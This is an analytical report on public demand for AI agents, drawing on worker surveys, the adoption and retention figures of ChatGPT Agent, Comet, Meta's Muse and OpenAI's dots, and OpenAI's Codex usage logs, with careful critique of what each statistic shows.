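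One possible explanation is that using AI makes people more willing to delegate, in which case demand for agents should grow as chatbots spread. Another is that people who already like the idea of delegating use AI more, in which case the remaining non-users will be harder to persuade. Pew's February survey somewhat supports the second explanation. In it, 60% of people who didn't use chatbots said a lack of interest was a major reason, and only 20% thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year.

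Wheeler and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of experience by statistically comparing people with similar general attitudes to AI, similar trust in the agent and similar frequency of use. Those who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, but only by 0.16 points on the 0–4 scale. Trust had a much stronger association. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more desired automation. Privacy concerns had no clear association once the model included the other factors. These results don't prove causation, and people rated their trust and their desire for automation in the same sitting, so the two ratings may partly reflect a single attitude.

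### What workers want to automate

The most detailed study of workers is Stanford's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025, recruited through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. The workers rated 844 tasks that can be done on a computer, taken from a US government database of occupations. Each worker first had a short spoken interview about their work and answered questions about enjoyment and job security, then rated only familiar tasks from their own occupation.

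Workers supposed that AI could do each task completely, then answered "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above 3, or "moderately", for 46.1% of tasks. Shao and colleagues describe this as a positive attitude to automation, but it's a mild one, since only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. The averages also don't show how much workers disagreed, because a task that half of them rated 1 and the other half rated 5 would average 3. The workplace tasks in Wheeler and colleagues' study scored about the same a year later, with an average of 1.96 on the 0–4 scale, which corresponds to 2.96 on this one.

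Workers who wanted at least moderate automation most often said it would free up time for high-value work (69% of responses). They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or associated with losing their job, though both correlations were weak. In arts, design and media, workers rated only 17.1% of tasks positively for automation. Among the 28% of workers who expressed fears or negative feelings about using AI in their daily work, the most common concern was distrust of its accuracy or reliability (45%), compared with 23% for losing their job. Better agents could therefore win over some reluctant workers, but probably not those in arts, design and media.

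Shao and colleagues also measured how much human involvement workers want. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. Equal partnership (H3) was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The researchers asked 52 AI experts which level was feasible with current technology. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and the same level for 26.9%.

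The agency ratings record how much collaboration workers thought "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is largely a prediction about how good the AI would be. A payroll clerk who wants to hand over the payroll, but expects AI to get it wrong, would report that it needs a lot of collaboration. The ratings therefore don't quite show that workers want to stay in control, though people often cite them as evidence of that. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), a later study of workers and developers, used nearly the same wording, so its answers are ambiguous in the same way. Wheeler and colleagues asked a similar question and found that, after accounting for other factors, the amount of collaboration people thought a task needed had no clear link to how much of it they wanted AI to do. I think the automation ratings are the better measure of demand for agents, and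 the agency ratings partly reflect what workers thought of AI in early 2025.

Workers also don't decide alone how much autonomy their employer's AI gets. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that preference studies mainly examine what workers want AI to do, but once an employer has deployed it, workers must work within the lines of authority and accountability that come with it. Workers answer differently when AI would have power over them. In YouGov's June survey, 61% definitely would not let AI decide whether they or a coworker got laid off, while 31% definitely would not let it assign their daily tasks.

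Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers a probability sample of 1,106 employed US adults from July 2026. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. That figure combines smaller shares across ten tasks, the most common of which was analysing data, at 7.1% of respondents.

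AI usually helped with only part of a task. It did all or nearly all of the work for 10% of people who design computer systems or software, and for fewer than 7% on every other task. Workers more often reported saving time when AI did most or all of a task (53% of tasks) than when it did only part (37%), although they may have handed over whole tasks where AI was already good at them. They used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including 6% with no changes, so most people were still at least looking at the work before they used it.

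## Who tries consumer agents and who keeps using them

Most people who answer surveys about agents have little or no experience with them. Three product launches provide evidence about people who have used them. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, its browser-using agent, and Perplexity released Comet. Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. ChatGPT Agent lost most of its users within months, while Muse had about 2.5 million daily users within six weeks. The companies count different things and Muse is still very new, so these figures are weak evidence of a sharp rise in demand.

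### ChatGPT Agent

Citing a person with knowledge of the project, the technology news site The Information reported that 4 million paying subscribers used the agent weekly around its launch, and fewer than 1 million did a few months later. The initial 4 million were about 11% of the 35 million paying subscribers who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

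OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. That goal apparently covered all of the roughly 680 million people who used ChatGPT weekly, so the peak of 11% of subscribers fell short of it. OpenAI launched the agent only on paid plans, and even if all 35 million subscribers had used it, it would have reached just 5% of weekly users. OpenAI had presumably planned a wider release, so the missed goal is weak evidence about demand.

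The fall to below 1 million is much better evidence. It means fewer than a quarter of the people who used the agent in its busiest week used it in the later week. The true share is probably lower, because some of the later users would have been new.

The person who spoke to The Information said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that browses the web. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some people didn't know it existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. The article also criticises the name, because other parts of ChatGPT could already browse the web and run code. Low awareness and a confusing name could explain why most subscribers never tried the agent, but slowness, mistakes and the lack of an obvious purpose are better explanations for why people who had tried it stopped.

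OpenAI's launch announcement supports the complaint about reliability. The agent scored 45.5% on a spreadsheet-editing benchmark, compared with 71.3% for people. The company also warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into sharing private data.

The agent also took some effort to use. Subscribers had to select "agent mode" from a menu and take over the agent's browser to log in before it could act on a site. Those not on the expensive Pro plan were limited to 40 messages a month, which left little room to learn by trial and error what the agent was good for.

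OpenAI first responded to weak demand by turning to narrower products such as Shopping Research, which recommends things to buy. The Decoder argues that people understand what these products are for and that developers can make them more reliable. Shopping Research is also closer to a tool than an agent, since it leaves the buying to the user.

### What Comet's early users did

Perplexity's browser provides a more detailed record of how people used an agent in 2025. Yang and colleagues drew three samples of people who used Comet on a computer between July 9 and October 22:

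- They measured adoption and intensity using data on every user, which covered millions of people and hundreds of millions of requests.
- They classified the occupations of 100,000 randomly chosen Comet users.
- They took a separate random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent, and sorted all of their agentic requests by purpose.

Productivity accounted for 36% of agentic requests, learning for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. Personal use made up 55% of requests, work 30% and education 16%. Although the agent could attempt almost anything on the web, ten of the 90 types of task in the classification made up 55% of requests.

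Many of these tasks don't need much autonomy. The most common was help with course exercises (9%), followed by summarising or analysing research (7%) and creating or editing documents (7%). Searching for products and searching for research made up 6% each. Making a purchase wasn't among the five most common tasks. All of these tasks meet Perplexity's definition of agentic use. But a chatbot could often do some of them, such as finding and summarising papers, with similar results, so they are weaker evidence of demand for delegation than the term "agentic" implies.

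The percentages are also shares of requests, so heavy users affect them more. A student who asked for help with 100 exercises counts as much as 100 people who each asked the agent to find a pair of shoes. Perplexity opened Comet to university students a month before the general public, which probably raised the share of requests for help with coursework.

Comet's agent users were far from typical of the public. People in digital technology made up 28% of those who adopted the agent and sent 30% of the requests. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they accounted for more than 70% of both. Adoption and use were also higher in richer and better-educated countries.

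Comet's first users made nine times as many agentic requests per person as those who got it at general release. They may have been keener, but they also had more time to use the agent before the study ended, up to 106 days compared with at most 21 for the general-release group.

The first group made nine times as many requests partly because they were twice as likely to use the agent at all. Among people who did use it, the gap was about four and a half times. The first group also had five times as long to make requests. If the researchers counted requests over the whole study, as their description suggests, the extra time alone could explain the remaining gap. The nine-fold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much keener early adopters are.

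Yang and colleagues report sustained growth, with 60% of the agent's adopters and half of all agentic requests coming in the three weeks after general release. But a product can grow this way while losing old users if enough new ones arrive. They also found that people tended to stick to the same topic from one request to the next, and that use shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers. Neither result shows how many of July's users were still using the agent in October.

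### Muse's first six weeks

Meta launched Muse in the US and Canada on September 8, 2026. The agent can browse the web, send emails, book travel and make purchases. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on October 21, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent. That is about 3% of the roughly 300 million adults in the two countries.

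Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported this as a quarter of adopters using it daily, which is a stronger claim. The figure would be 25% if the same 2.5 million people used Muse every day and the other 7.5 million had given up, but also if all 10 million used it once every four days. The first pattern would suggest that Muse has a devoted minority of users, and the second that nearly everyone who sets it up finds it occasionally useful.

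Outside estimates support the size of the daily audience. Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, put Muse at 2.5 million daily users on October 16 and 10.9 million downloads after 40 days, so daily users equaled about 23% of downloads. TechCrunch first reported these estimates, and Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) reprinted them.

Shopping was the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of users shopped with it, and their average purchase was over $200. A few expensive purchases could have raised that average, and Meta didn't give a median. Zuckerberg said purchase volume in the first week was so high that Meta had to get Stripe, its payments partner, to raise credit limits.

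This is consistent with the surveys in which most people didn't want an agent to buy things for them, because a quarter of Muse's users would still be less than 1% of adults in the two countries. Even Conjointly's Australian survey, one of the least favourable to agents, found that 7% of people would let one make a purchase unchecked. Zuckerberg also didn't say how often users approved a purchase before Muse made it.

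### What counts as use when the agent makes contact

About three weeks after Muse launched, more than 3 million people a week were giving it at least one prompt and more than 4 million were using it "in some way", according to leaked internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. So roughly a million people, a quarter of the larger group, counted as weekly users without prompting it.

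The two figures would be nearly the same for a chatbot, because there is little to do except type, but a personal agent can contact the user first. Suppose an agent notices that someone's internet bill has gone up, finds a cheaper plan and asks whether to switch. If the person taps "yes", they have delegated a useful job without writing a prompt. If they open the notification and dismiss it, they may also count as having used the agent. If the agent files their receipts every week, they may not count as a user at all, even though they'd miss it if it stopped.

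Counting prompts therefore misses some successful delegation, while counting any contact includes people who only glanced at a notification. A company can also raise the contact count by sending more notifications. More informative measures would be how many of the agent's suggestions people accepted, how many completed tasks they kept, and whether they left their accounts connected. Meta's daily figure of 25% is also ambiguous because Zuckerberg didn't define "use". If prompts were as common among daily users as among weekly users, about 19% of people with a Muse agent would prompt it on a given day.

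Muse's early figures also look better because so many of its users were new. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) put downloads at about 5 million on October 1. Sensor Tower's estimate for mid-October was more than twice that, so over half of the people who had downloaded Muse by then did so in roughly the previous three weeks. People generally use a new app most in their first few days. As growth slows, the 25% figure will probably fall even if nobody's habits change.

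Retention data avoid this problem because they follow people from the day they install the app. Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of Muse's US users were still using it after 7 days and 23% after 14 days. The averages for rival apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were 19% and 16%. Muse gained its lead in the first week, but the lead shrank from 11 percentage points to 7 in the second, when its retention fell by almost a quarter, compared with about a sixth for its rivals.

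ChatGPT Agent lost three-quarters of its peak users, but more than three-quarters of Muse's users had also left after two weeks, as had 84% of users of some very successful chatbots. The measures differ, since ChatGPT Agent's figures count anyone active in a week and Sensor Tower's usually count activity on a particular day. Still, most people who try a consumer app stop using it, and successful apps grow because enough new people arrive and enough of them stay. ChatGPT Agent's audience shrank because too few new users replaced the ones it lost.

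Zuckerberg said that retention among the earliest adopters seemed to improve the longer they used Muse. We would expect this even if Muse never became more useful to anyone, because the least interested people leave first, so those who remain after a month are less likely than new users to leave in the next week.

Sensor Tower's figures for Muse stop at two weeks, and Meta's stop at six. ChatGPT Agent's audience took a few months to collapse, so Muse was too new in October to have had a similar collapse in its audience.

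### OpenAI's dots and their approval rules

OpenAI returned to general-purpose consumer agents on September 29, 2026, three weeks after Muse appeared. Its dots can do much more on their own than ChatGPT Agent could, but OpenAI still requires the user's approval for many of the steps that survey respondents worry about.

A dot starts with access only to its own cloud computer and the apps the user allows, and it requests more access when a task needs it. In an early review, *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) found that these requests "felt natural" and made it easy to become comfortable with giving the dot more access. After a few days he was using his dot more and more, although he disliked being limited to one. This is one technology writer's first impression, formed just after OpenAI's launch event, so it is weak evidence of how most people will react.

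When a dot does background research on its own initiative, it can read information but not change anything, according to Keverenge. Users can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and they can watch the dot's work and redirect it. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner and suggests two meals with prices. After the user picks one, the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. Users can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

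In the US, subscribers use a feature called ChatGPT Wallet to approve purchases made by a dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Logging in now takes less effort than it did with ChatGPT Agent. Since December 2, users can approve a saved login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it (Xcelcor, 2026, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*). OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, so an agent that stays signed in is more convenient but also more exposed.

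| | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a task | The user, who can also schedule repeats | The user or the dot |
| Logging in to a website | The user takes over the browser | The user approves a saved login, and the dot stays signed in |
| Purchases | The agent asks for permission | The user approves them, in the US through ChatGPT Wallet |
| What it won't do | Bank transfers | Password changes |
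| Cheapest personal plan with access | Plus, $20 a month | Plus, $20 a month |

OpenAI has made supervision easier, but users still approve purchases. Many people in the surveys wanted something close to this, with AI doing the work but asking before it spends money. OpenAI sets many of these rules, so they don't show that users would choose them.

Until December, a dot on a personal account cost at least $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described these Pro subscribers as power users and "really eager early adopters", and worked with them to improve the product. Data from dots' first two months would therefore have much the same selection problem as data from Comet's first cohort. OpenAI also didn't count dots towards these subscribers' plan limits in the first month, so they had less reason than usual to ration their use.

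OpenAI had to make dots cheaper to run before releasing them more widely. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had said a mass release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then began sending some tasks to cheaper models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. It tested dots with some Plus subscribers in November before opening them to all Plus subscribers.

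The new audience could be very large, since OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers in December, according to *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). As with Enterprise accounts, though, people may have access to a dot without wanting one.

### Why 2026 looks different

ChatGPT Agent and Muse drew similar numbers of users at first. ChatGPT Agent peaked at 4 million weekly users, all of them paying subscribers. Muse, which was free, had just over 4 million about three weeks after its launch and kept growing at least until mid-October.

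Distribution probably explains much of that growth. Meta promoted Muse across apps that 3.6 billion people use every day. Sensor Tower estimates that Meta spent 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in October, up from 23% in September. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) notes that the dollar amounts can't be determined from these percentages, but Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among US brands by number of advertisements seen.

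Muse reached 10 million US downloads in its first 40 days. Only 11 other apps had done that, most recently Threads, Meta's social network. Threads isn't an agent, so Meta can evidently launch an app this successfully without any special demand for agents. ChatGPT's mobile app had 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days, according to 凤凰网's *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026). That comparison makes Muse look stronger than it should, because many people were already using ChatGPT on the web when its app came out.

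ChatGPT Agent also had a large potential audience, with 35 million subscribers already using ChatGPT every week. But it was an option in a menu, and some people didn't know it was there.

Price also affects who tries an agent. Muse is free for most people, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to make. Zuckerberg described Muse as very expensive to run and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. For now, Meta is paying for much of the use it reports, so the figures don't show how many people would pay what an agent costs. Price doesn't explain ChatGPT Agent's decline very well, because its users had already paid for their subscriptions and another request cost them nothing unless they had used up their allowance. Price also can't explain why Muse retains more users than chatbots do, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok can also be used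 for free.

Better models are a more plausible reason for people to come back. Agents improved a lot between July 2025 and September 2026, and better models help to fix problems like those reported with ChatGPT Agent's speed and reliability. The most direct evidence comes from Meta, which says that switching to its newer model, Muse Wonder, improved engagement and retention within Muse. The app, its price and its promotion presumably changed less than the model did, so this is a better comparison than one between two companies' products. But Meta gave no figures and didn't say whether it had compared similar users at the same time.

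People may also find it easier to see what the newer agents are for. Meta says people use Muse most often for shopping, and next most often connect it to services such as email and calendars. The companies' marketing alone doesn't explain this. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* called dots "built to handle everything", which is no clearer than the pitch for ChatGPT Agent. In December, OpenAI gave more specific examples, such as catching an increase in an internet bill or watching for flats within a budget.

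The newer agents' ability to start a task may matter more than the examples. People had to think of a job for ChatGPT Agent, and many apparently couldn't. A dot can suggest the job, so the user only has to recognise a good idea. This would help with the problem that The Information's source described. It would also raise the number of people counted as users without having prompted the agent, whether or not they find it helpful.

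Novelty could still explain much of Muse's success. ChatGPT Agent also peaked around its launch, and Muse's figures come from a period of heavy advertising when most of its users had just joined. Muse's retention after two weeks is a good sign, but chatbots with lower early retention later attracted hundreds of millions of people, and many apps fade after a strong start.

On this evidence, distribution and price explain most of the difference in how many people tried the agents. Better models and suggestions from the agent are the most likely reasons for Muse's stronger first week, though nobody has measured their effects separately. Dots on the Plus plan will allow a fairer comparison with 2025, because the company and the monthly price are the same as for ChatGPT Agent. If well over 11% of Plus subscribers give their dots work every week by spring 2027, it will be hard to attribute the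 change to Meta's advertising or to novelty. If the share peaks in December and then falls by three-quarters, better models will not have solved the problem that ended ChatGPT Agent.

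## Chat and agent use compared in OpenAI's logs

Codex, another OpenAI agent, gained users in late 2025 while ChatGPT Agent lost them. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line program for software developers, then turned it into an app for coding and other computer work. OpenAI's logs cover both Codex and ChatGPT, which share many customers, so they allow a comparison of agent and chatbot use.

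### What people ask of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the usual baseline for chatbot use. It sorts messages by intent into "asking" (seeking information or help with a decision), "doing" (requesting that the model carry out a task) and "expressing" (reflection and emotional communication). According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, asking made up nearly half of all prompts, more than doing.

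A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied these labels to conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. "Asking" was the most common intent in all four countries throughout the study period. Conversations about programming, translation and CVs were mostly labelled "doing", while those about health, money and current affairs tended to be labelled "asking".

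The labels "asking" and "doing" don't correspond to demand for tools and demand for agents. Having ChatGPT translate a letter counts as doing, although it's a tool-like use. A question about how to cancel a gym membership counts as asking, but the user might have preferred an agent that cancelled it.

People who stay with ChatGPT also seem to use it more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that individual users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The rise in messages may partly reflect light users dropping out, since OpenAI doesn't say whether it counts people who quit as sending zero messages. The task count includes every kind a user has ever tried, so it can't fall even if they later use ChatGPT for fewer kinds of task.

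### How the Codex study worked

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups: individual users on free or personal paid plans, organisational users on Business or Enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. Two of them, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, are university researchers who worked on the study as paid contractors for the company.

In *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, Constantin (2026) stresses that every metric in the study comes from OpenAI. The company sells Codex, so it has a reason to prefer measures that make agents look popular. But some of the results it published don't make them look popular, including the finding that very few individual users had tried Codex.

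The researchers used AI classifiers, rather than reading the messages themselves, to label the type of task, the type of user and, for a small sample, how long the task would take an experienced person. They checked the user labels against the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. The classifier labelled more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. Engineers and salespeople are fairly easy to tell apart, so this test doesn't show how well the classifier handles harder cases, such as a biologist who writes code to analyse her data.

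A bigger limitation is that the logs cover only OpenAI's products. A programmer who chats with ChatGPT but writes code with Anthropic's Claude Code would look in the logs like someone who doesn't use agents. The share of people who use Codex is therefore a lower bound on the share who use any agent, and the gap between the two is probably widest among programmers.

### Few users, many tokens

In the 28 days to June 11, 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users and 17.3% of active organisational users used Codex at least once. (An active user is anyone who used either ChatGPT or Codex.) But Codex generated 16.5% of the output tokens that individual users received from the two products, and 63.3% of those that organisational users received.

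Together, these two measures show that the average Codex user gets about ten times as much output from Codex as the average active user gets from ChatGPT. Suppose 100 active organisational users generate 1,000 units of output. About 17 of them use Codex, which produces 633 units, or about 37 per Codex user. ChatGPT produces the other 367 units, or about 3.7 per active user.

| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI workers |
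|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex output per Codex user ÷ ChatGPT output per active user | About 20 or more | About 10 | About 500 |

People who use Codex probably use ChatGPT more than their colleagues do, so the tenfold figure doesn't mean that a person who takes up Codex starts to get ten times as much output from AI. If Codex users got three times the average output from ChatGPT, for example, they would get only about 3.3 times as much from Codex as from ChatGPT.

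It also doesn't mean that people want the agent ten times as much. A chatbot mostly writes text for its user to read, so the user's time and patience limit how much it writes. An agent also generates text as it works, and nobody may ever read most of it. If a programmer asks for a bug fix, a chatbot might reply with 500 tokens of corrected code. An agent might write a plan, edit four files, run the tests, find that two fail and try again, using 10,000 tokens in total. That is 20 times as many tokens for the same request. A worse agent that needed three times as many attempts would generate even more tokens and leave the programmer less satisfied.

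Token use is better evidence of demand when the customer pays for the tokens. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Codex's pricing is usage-based and that administrators on some plans for organisations can cap spending. A firm that keeps paying a growing bill presumably thinks it is getting something of value. OpenAI's own workers have no usage limits, so their 99.8% is much weaker evidence of what the output is worth.

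An agent's rising share of tokens also doesn't show that it is replacing a chatbot. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) says that the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now generates more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex. Over roughly the same period, total output for the median employee in a legal role rose 13-fold. Suppose a lawyer used only ChatGPT in November 2025, her total output then grew 13-fold, and 15% of it now comes from ChatGPT. She would be getting almost twice as much from ChatGPT as before (15% of 13 is 1.95). Johnston and colleagues conclude that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work at OpenAI. That may well be right for the company as a whole, where ChatGPT's share is only 0.2%, but smaller shifts at other firms could come from adding agent use to the same amount of chat.

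### The average engineer and the total for engineers

Johnston and colleagues had job titles for workers at some of the organisations. The average engineer at these organisations generated 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex, five times the share at the start of the year. When all the engineers' tokens are combined, however, Codex generated 88.3% of them.

Both figures can be right because the average gives every engineer equal weight, while the total gives more weight to engineers who generate more tokens. Suppose a team has ten engineers who each generate 1,000 tokens with ChatGPT, and three of them also generate 25,000 tokens each with Codex. Codex's share is 0% for seven engineers and about 96% for the other three, so the average is 29%. But Codex accounts for 75,000 of the team's 85,000 tokens, or 88%.

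In this example, seven of the team's ten members had never opened an agent, but someone who read only the 88% figure would think the team had moved to agents. The real engineers seem to be similarly divided, since Johnston and colleagues attribute the low averages mainly to the limited number of people who use Codex at all. Because nobody's share can exceed 100%, an average of 26.8% means that at least 26.8% of the engineers used Codex during those 28 days.

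The gap is proportionally even wider among legal staff. Codex generated 17.6% of their total output but only 1.9% of the average legal staff member's output. For people who work with data and analytics, the average share was 15.2%.

Use is also concentrated in certain firms. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the top 10% of firms by AI usage generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle 10% in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June. The heaviest-using firms therefore have a growing influence on the totals. Per-person averages are a better guide to what most office workers want from AI, and they still point to chat. The totals are more useful for predicting how much computing power agents will need.

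### The spread beyond developers

Non-developers have been the fastest-growing group of Codex users. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, their number rose 137-fold among individual users, 189-fold among organisational users and 12-fold within OpenAI. Some mainly use Codex for office work, and others mainly for personal matters such as hobbies or household finances.

These multiples are so large partly because the starting numbers were tiny. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users at the start of June, about 20% of whom were knowledge workers rather than developers. That is roughly a million people, or about one for every thousand weekly ChatGPT users that summer.

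Codex also changed a great deal over those ten months. Few people outside software would use a command-line program, whatever they thought of agents. OpenAI later launched desktop apps, opened Codex to people on its free and cheapest plans, and released an update aimed at knowledge work. At least some of the growth must come from people who would have used Codex earlier if they could have. The growth is good evidence that agents appeal to people other than programmers, but not that office workers' tastes changed in less than a year.

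Inside OpenAI, lawyers and recruiters took up Codex, the company's own agent, later than engineers but switched to it much faster. Codex's share of their output tokens rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex across their work at the time, so the speed of this switch is a doubtful guide to other firms.

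Non-developers may use Codex for work they didn't do before. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. A finance analyst who has an agent write a script to clean up a spreadsheet might never have asked a chatbot for one, because she wouldn't have known how to run it. In such cases the agent meets a demand that chat didn't, so agent use can grow without reducing chat use. But workers in sales, marketing and recruiting often used Codex to produce documents and similar material, which a chatbot can also draft.

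### Longer tasks

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long people's requests would take an experienced person without AI. They had a model make these estimates for requests from a random 0.1% of individual users who let OpenAI train models on their data. The table shows the share of sampled Codex users who made at least one request during the month that was estimated to take longer than a given time.

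| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| More than 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

If these estimates are roughly right, a quarter of Codex's individual users now give it at least one job a month that would take a person a full working day. This is some of the study's best evidence that people want to delegate, because it doesn't depend on how much text the agent generates, and people only ask for a day's work if they want it done.

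However, the measure also rises when people make more requests. If one request in every 100 is for more than eight hours of work, someone who makes two requests in a month has a 2% chance of making at least one that long, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Those percentages are almost the same as the real ones, even though the mix of requests in the example never changes. The average user's requests are unlikely to have risen 15-fold in five months, so people probably did start asking for bigger jobs. But the twelvefold increase overstates the change in a typical request if use also became more frequent. The share of all requests that exceeded eight hours would have been more informative.

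The estimates have other weaknesses. OpenAI calls them "directional rather than exact" because a model made them. The figures could also rise without anyone changing their habits if people who joined between December and May wanted different things from existing Codex users. And the figures describe what people asked for, whether or not Codex succeeded, and it may have failed at many of the eight-hour jobs.

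People also tended to make their largest request first. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be for work that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues interpret this as users giving Codex a broad job and then asking for narrower refinements, which suggests that people often stay involved after they delegate a whole job.

### Several agents at once

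While an agent works for minutes or hours, its user can start another, but most Codex users outside OpenAI rarely do. In the week before June 11, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users never ran two agents at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week.

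Total running time is similarly uneven. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Slow agents inflate these figures, especially if a user tires of waiting and starts a second one.

Another sign of commitment is the use of "skills", which are saved instructions that let Codex handle a kind of task the same way each time. The share of Codex users who used at least one in a week rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. The total includes skills that come with Codex, such as generating images, and using those shows little commitment. But the growth came especially from plugins, which add skills for things like spreadsheets and slides, and from skills written by users or their organisations. Writing a skill is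 only worth the effort if you expect to delegate the same task again, so it is better evidence of lasting demand than a single long request.

Individual and organisational users of Codex look similar on these measures. About a third of each group ran agents in parallel (36% of individual users and 33% of organisational users), and a little over a quarter used skills (26% and 30%). The main difference is that using Codex at all was at least 17 times as common among organisational users. Johnston and colleagues argue that, because the same models are available to everyone, such gaps show the importance of context, such as access to files, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the work. Organisational users also have more suitable work to hand over, such as software projects and monthly sales reports, than most people have at home.

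### Weekly users since June

The study's data end in June 2026, and the number of people using OpenAI's agents has grown a lot since then. On July 9, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent inside ChatGPT that makes documents, spreadsheets and slides, connects to services such as Slack, and can work on a project for hours. The company now usually reports a combined figure for ChatGPT Work and Codex.

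| Date (2026) | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex |
| Early June | More than 5 million | Codex |
| July 21 | More than 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Late September | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

*OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) gives the March figure, and *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (新浪网, 2026) reports the September figure from OpenAI's developer conference. All the figures are OpenAI's own counts.

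The jump in July had several causes besides demand for agents. OpenAI had just added a second product to the count and shown it to existing ChatGPT users. It had also released a better model, GPT-5.6, and use of the agents rose about 2.5 times in the following week. At the same time, according to 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), OpenAI reset everyone's usage allowance when it reached 6 million users and again at 8 million, and temporarily removed the five-hour usage limits on several paid plans. Generous limits and frequent announcements could easily have persuaded more people to try an agent.

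The same article criticizes OpenAI for not explaining what counted as active use. That matters more for ChatGPT Work than it did for Codex, because people had to seek out Codex, whereas a ChatGPT user might select Work once, ask an ordinary question and count as one of the 35 million. The Next Web also points out that a weekly count doesn't show how many people pay or keep coming back.

Even if the count of agent users is taken at face value, they are a small minority of OpenAI's audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, so the 35 million agent users were about 3% of it. In July, when ChatGPT had about 1 billion weekly users, the agents' 10 million users were about 1%, so their share roughly tripled in ten weeks. Over the same summer, ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users, eight times as many as the two agents gained,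 so the audience for chat grew too.

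## How much independence users give their agents

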